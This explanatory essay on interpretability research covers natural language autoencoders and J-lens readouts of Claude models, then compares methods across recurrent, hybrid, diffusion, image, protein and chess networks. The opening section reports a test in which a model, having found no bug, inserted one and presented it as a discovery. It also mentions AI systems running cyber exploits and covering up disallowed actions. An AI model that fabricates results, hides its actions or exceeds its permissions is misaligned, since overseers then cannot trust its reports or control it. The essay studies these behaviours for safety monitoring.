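Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder had referred to Russian before the word "vodka", the obvious possible cause, appeared. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

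The researchers examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model wrote in it, and they suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language.

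The internal evidence led the engineers to faulty training data, which they could confirm without trusting the autoencoder. But the faulty data doesn't confirm that the model held a belief about the user's first language. The model could have learned that certain English prompts go with Russian replies without representing anything about who wrote them, and the verbaliser might then have described this association as a belief about the user. The engineers didn't need to settle the question, because correcting the data was the obvious remedy either way.

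The difference between an association and an intention matters much more with agents. In pre-release tests, Opus 4.6 searched a large codebase for a bug and found none. It then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. Gurnee and colleagues found "panic" in the J-lens readout at the comma where the model changed course. They found "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

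These readouts help show when the model made the decision, and they make it less likely that the bug was an honest mistake. They are weaker evidence of a motive. "Fake" accurately describes the bug, so the word might reflect that the model recognized what it was adding rather than that it wished to deceive. "Panic" might refer to the model's own state or to a kernel panic, a kind of system crash. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to ablate each direction and see whether the model still fabricated the bug.

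The same ambiguity arises in more serious incidents. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions. He says that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic's *Alignment* page includes an October 2026 report on unintended actions during tests and internal use of Claude. In such a report, Anthropic has to explain its own product's conduct to outsiders, so whether it judges an action to be a mistake or deliberate also affects the company's reputation.

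### Who can check the findings

Anthropic makes Claude and investigates it, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments without the weights. The company invited commentary on the J-lens study. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* names Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory behind the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they had several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and that the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions. These discussions probably improved the study, but they don't replace independent replication.

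Public summaries can overstate the evidence. Anthropic told general readers that without these representations Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". The experiments supporting that claim covered fourteen tasks, and how much performance fell depended on the task and on how many layers the researchers altered.

The methods are easier to check than the findings about Claude. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code for the J++ lens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained autoencoders for popular open models. Chalnev had independently developed a closely related autoencoder, which makes it less likely that the approach works only for Anthropic. Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small J-lens example on an open model. Others have used the J-lens for new purposes. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses it to look for backdoors by comparing models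 before and after further training, and *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) applies it to collusion between agents. However, if an open model lacks a behaviour that Claude has, failing to find the mechanism in that model is not evidence against the original result.

Models also change faster than researchers can study them. The J-lens study appeared in July 2026 and dealt mainly with Sonnet 4.5. By December, Lindsey was describing the unstated reasoning of Claude Mythos 5.2. Computing a new J-lens is fairly quick, but a natural language autoencoder requires training two large models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an existing autoencoder loses little accuracy on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model. That helps with minor updates, but doesn't show that the autoencoder would work on a newly trained model with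 different activations.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, a year after Google DeepMind announced its turn to pragmatic work, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic. The interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, but over the previous year it had moved toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring models for misalignment that they don't express in words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

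One reason to investigate frontier models is that reading a model's output may stop being a reliable way to supervise it. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the growing number of incidents, because somebody has to find their causes and explain them to the public. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect the alignment of future models.

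These reasons concern what safety work now requires. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a less flattering account, in which researchers gave up hope of a single technique because their maps of models' features had disappointed them.

Both explanations could be true of Anthropic. The J-lens and natural language autoencoders don't require tracing a complete circuit, so they suit a team that needs answers soon. Monitoring also has to work on whichever model the company is currently running, which gives the team another reason to focus on the newest and largest language models.

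## Comparisons with other architectures and other kinds of data

Claude is a very large transformer that works with text, so studying Claude alone can't show whether a finding depends on architecture, type of data or size. Researchers can separate these factors by changing one at a time. Some have studied other architectures trained on text, and others have studied transformers trained on images or proteins. Only a few of these studies also vary size.

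### Recurrent models

Instead of looking back at every earlier position, as attention heads can, a recurrent model carries a state of fixed size through the text and updates it at each token. In Mamba, one of the best-known recent designs, a layer does roughly this:

new state = A × old state + B × input

output = C × new state + D × input

If A is 0.9 at every step, 35 percent of an input's contribution remains after ten tokens, but if A is 0.5, only 0.1 percent remains. Mamba recalculates A, B and C for each token, so it can keep some information and drop the rest.

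Mamba, like a transformer, has a residual stream, so methods that only read from or write to the stream should carry over. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested such methods on two recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV. The tuned lens worked much as it does in transformers, with predictions that improved steadily from layer to layer. Linear probes also worked. The researchers fine-tuned Mamba to answer wrongly whenever a prompt contained the name Bob. Probes trained only on prompts about Alice, which the model answered correctly, could still recover the right answers on prompts about Bob.

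Steering worked less well, changing the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and by at most 0.2 in a transformer of similar size pre-trained on the same dataset. Adding a steering vector to the compressed state as well as the residual stream increased the effect only slightly, although Paulo and colleagues had expected the state to make recurrent models easier to steer.

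Circuit analysis needed more adaptation because Mamba moves information between positions both through its state and through a short convolution, which mixes each token's vector with those of the tokens just before it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied name completion in a 370-million-parameter model, using sentences with three names. Patching suggested that layer 39 of 48 was a bottleneck. That layer's convolution moves each name one position forward before the name enters the state. When the researchers subtracted a name's average activation there and added another's, the model preferred the new name more than 95 percent of the time.

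Automated circuit discovery also worked on Mamba, but the resulting account is much less complete than the one for GPT-2 small. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could not explain how information moves between names before layer 39, how later layers decode the answer, or why the names move forward.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared features instead of circuits. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M and a Mamba model of similar size that had learned from the same dataset. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds, so changing the architecture made little more difference than changing the seed. When they compared neurons instead, they found almost no similarity.

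However, the closest matches were mostly latents for single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Autoencoders can find such latents even in networks with random weights, so the matches may reflect the text more than what the two models learned. Latents for more complex patterns typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

It is also unclear whether Mamba performs induction as transformers do. *Towards Universality* reports a similar circuit in Mamba, with the same shift by one position. But in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found that on artificial recall tasks, transformers used induction while Mamba and most similar models used a single layer. When they removed Mamba's short convolutions, it could learn induction on one of the tasks. The convolution can combine "blue" and "fork" at the position of "fork",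 as the first head in a transformer's induction circuit does, which may be why Mamba doesn't need a second layer. Both findings could be right, since *Towards Universality* studied a model pre-trained on ordinary text rather than one trained on artificial tasks.

### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

Many recent language models combine a few attention layers with a larger number of recurrent ones. Qwen3.5-9B has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers, and most of Kimi K3's layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which is also recurrent.

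*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) concludes that the recurrent layers in hybrid models contribute nothing to retrieving information from the prompt. Retrieval stayed almost perfect with as few as 15 percent of the attention heads, and ablating every head destroyed it. These results show only that attention is necessary, because the recurrent layers were still running when retrieval succeeded and could have contributed to it.

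Later experiments suggest that recurrent layers do help models look up information in a prompt. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave models a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one word. Removing the first block of recurrent layers in Qwen3.5-9B reduced its accuracy from 100 percent to 1 percent, even though every attention layer was intact. A later recurrent block determines which entry the next attention layer looks up. The researchers took this block's output from a prompt about one word and inserted it into a prompt about another. In 99 percent of cases, the model answered the question from the first prompt.

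Removing that later block left Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy at 100 percent, because subsequent attention layers recovered the answer. In the 0.8-billion-parameter version, removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to 13 percent. Self-repair therefore occurs in hybrids too, and here the larger model had more of it. Zeng and colleagues found that, across six sizes of Qwen3.5, the larger models spread this work over a chain of recurrent blocks.

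In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) studied two-step questions. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model has to identify Alice before it can say where the ball is. They copied the residual stream at the last token from one story into another, with the stories arranged so that the name, the position of the fact and the original answer each pointed to a different place. Attention did most of the retrieval, using the name to find the place in all twelve models they tested, including ordinary transformers. But in four of seven hybrids, changing a fact in the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer also multiplied the odds of the answer matching that fact by 1.3 to 2.7.

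Methods that examine only the residual stream can miss information held in the recurrent state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the Jacobian lens to the state and scored how reliably the lens recovered known intermediate steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. For arithmetic in Mamba-2, the lens scored 0.80 on the state and 0.46 on the residual stream.

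Their interventions were less reliable. When a question has an unstated intermediate step, replacing Brazil with Mexico in that step should change the answer from Portuguese to Spanish. But such edits often made the model output the new concept, here Mexico, instead of the answer that follows from it. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in hybrid models, where steering the attention heads improved factual recall but steering the Mamba heads barely helped.

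### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models are usually transformers, but they don't generate text from left to right. They start with masked text and fill in the gaps over several steps, using the text on both sides of each gap. When the architecture and training text are the same, comparing them with ordinary language models shows how much interpretability findings depend on the order of generation.

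Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small models of both kinds with the same architecture and data. Both kinds needed at least two layers for induction and acquired it abruptly. In the diffusion models, one first-layer head records the token before a gap and another records the token after it. Heads in the next layer use these records to find the same passage elsewhere, and whether that passage comes before or after the gap makes almost no difference. When the two sides of a gap pointed to different answers, the models gave both about the same probability, and ablating either first-layer head made the models favour the answer that the other head supported.

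Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied existing diffusion models made by retraining autoregressive ones: Dream-7B, from Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA-7B, from Llama-2-7B. For each task, they selected the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effects in each model. The table shows roughly how many of these connections the original and converted models share, calculated from the published overlaps. For the Qwen pair, it also shows the average layer of the selected connections' effects before and after conversion.

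| Task | Shared, Qwen pair | Shared, Llama pair | Average layer, Qwen pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing names | 320 | 160 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| Choosing a later year | 450 | 100 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 16 | 60 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
| Filling a gap in a text | 370 | 35 | 13.7 → 3.8 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves more of the mechanism when the answer depends only on the preceding text, as in the first two tasks. The average layers support this better than the shared connections do. In both pairs, the computation moved to much earlier layers on the last two tasks, but the Qwen pair shared more connections for filling gaps than for completing names. The conversion also changed the training data, so the new way of generating text may not be the only cause of the differences.

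Sparse autoencoders also needed some adaptation for diffusion language models. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had to decide whether to train them on masked or visible positions, and how to steer a model that revises its text over many steps. The autoencoders produced interpretable latents, but replacing activations in Dream's early layers with their reconstructions sometimes lowered the model's prediction error. This replacement usually raises the error in ordinary language models, so the change in error is harder to interpret in diffusion models.

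### Transformers for images and proteins

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each one much like a token. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. Because its residual stream is a sum, they could divide the representation of an image into contributions from individual heads and patches, as others had done with the output scores of language models. They found heads that specialised in properties such as shape, colour and location.

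The method carried over because the architecture was the same, but the researchers still used language to interpret the results. CLIP represents images and captions in the same space, so they could look for phrases that matched each head's output. A vision transformer trained only on images has no built-in link to words.

Protein models are harder to interpret, because even an expert can't read a sequence of amino acids like a sentence. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a transformer that predicts missing amino acids. They interpreted the latents by comparing them with annotations in Swiss-Prot, a database where biologists record features such as binding sites. Up to 2,548 latents in a layer matched known biological concepts, compared with at most 46 neurons.

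This check can only confirm what biologists have already recorded. If a latent is active where the database has no annotation, the latent may be wrong or the database may be incomplete, and it takes other biological evidence to tell which.

### What makes text convenient

Researchers can read a language model's input and output text. In a protein model, even the logit lens would give only a list of amino acids.

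It is also easy to change one part of a text without disturbing the rest. Replacing one single-token name with another leaves every other token in the same position, so the activations from the two runs can be compared position by position. Zeng and colleagues relied on this when they moved activations between prompts that had the same length and list of pairs and differed only in the queried word. A computer can easily generate hundreds of such prompt pairs, along with the correct answers.

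Text is easy to understand and to edit precisely, while other kinds of data usually have only one of these advantages. Photographs are easy to understand but hard to edit as precisely as text. Swapping one amino acid in a protein sequence is as easy as swapping a word, but finding out what the change does may require a laboratory experiment.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters didn't know

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system with a convolutional network, learned chess only by playing against itself, so its architecture and data are both unlike a language model's. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues investigated whether AlphaZero had learned concepts that people lacked.

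Researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the moves it chose from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, and if it was easier to describe using AlphaZero's games than human ones. They then chose positions that illustrated the concept each remaining direction represented.

Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Four players are too few to measure the benefit precisely, and practice with unusual puzzles could explain part of the improvement. The result still suggests that researchers can extract knowledge from a network and teach it to experts who didn't have it.

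The grandmasters learned from examples, so nobody had to put the concepts into words. Language model researchers often judge a feature by whether a short description predicts when it is active. A concept that people have never named could easily fail that test.

### Do different networks learn the same things?

The universality hypothesis is that different networks learn similar features and circuits. Sawant and Krejčí think the effort to understand language models depends on it, and they state a narrower version, limited to similar networks trained on similar data.

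The best evidence for similar circuits comes from hybrid models. Zeng and colleagues replaced the recurrent blocks that direct retrieval in IBM's Granite 4.0 models with blocks from Qwen3.5, which uses a different kind of recurrence. Retrieval accuracy recovered to between 92 and 94 percent without changing either model's weights. The two separately trained models had evidently learned compatible ways to specify what to look up. This result is more convincing than a correlation between latents because the borrowed blocks had to work inside another model.

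Other results contradict a strong version of the hypothesis. Mamba can recall a pair with one layer where a transformer uses two, and Arora and colleagues stress that models with similar accuracy may work in substantively different ways. The converted diffusion models keep few of the original connections on some tasks, even though they started with the same weights. The evidence for identical circuits is weaker than the evidence for a shared division of labour, in which one part of a network specifies what to find and another retrieves it.

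There is much less evidence that models trained on different kinds of data learn similar things. Sparse autoencoders find recognisable latents in both language and protein models, but this shows only that the method works on both. The AlphaZero results also do not show that its concepts have counterparts in other networks.

Researchers who study only transformers can't tell which of their findings apply to other architectures. They might conclude that induction needs two layers because language requires it, when the cause may be a limitation of attention. Mamba has oddities too. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that one of the four positions in its convolution was always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code. Without comparing Mamba to other architectures, someone could easily mistake this for part of how the model handles language.

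One argument for concentrating on large language models is that interpretability has a practical purpose, so researchers should study the systems people use. A general theory of neural networks would be valuable, but a safety team with limited time has more reason to study Claude than a chess program. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it no longer favours studying only standard transformers, because models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 also use recurrent states. Barez and colleagues point out that earlier work on transformers leaves open how recurrent states store information and whether they use superposition, and researchers will need to answer those questions to understand these models.
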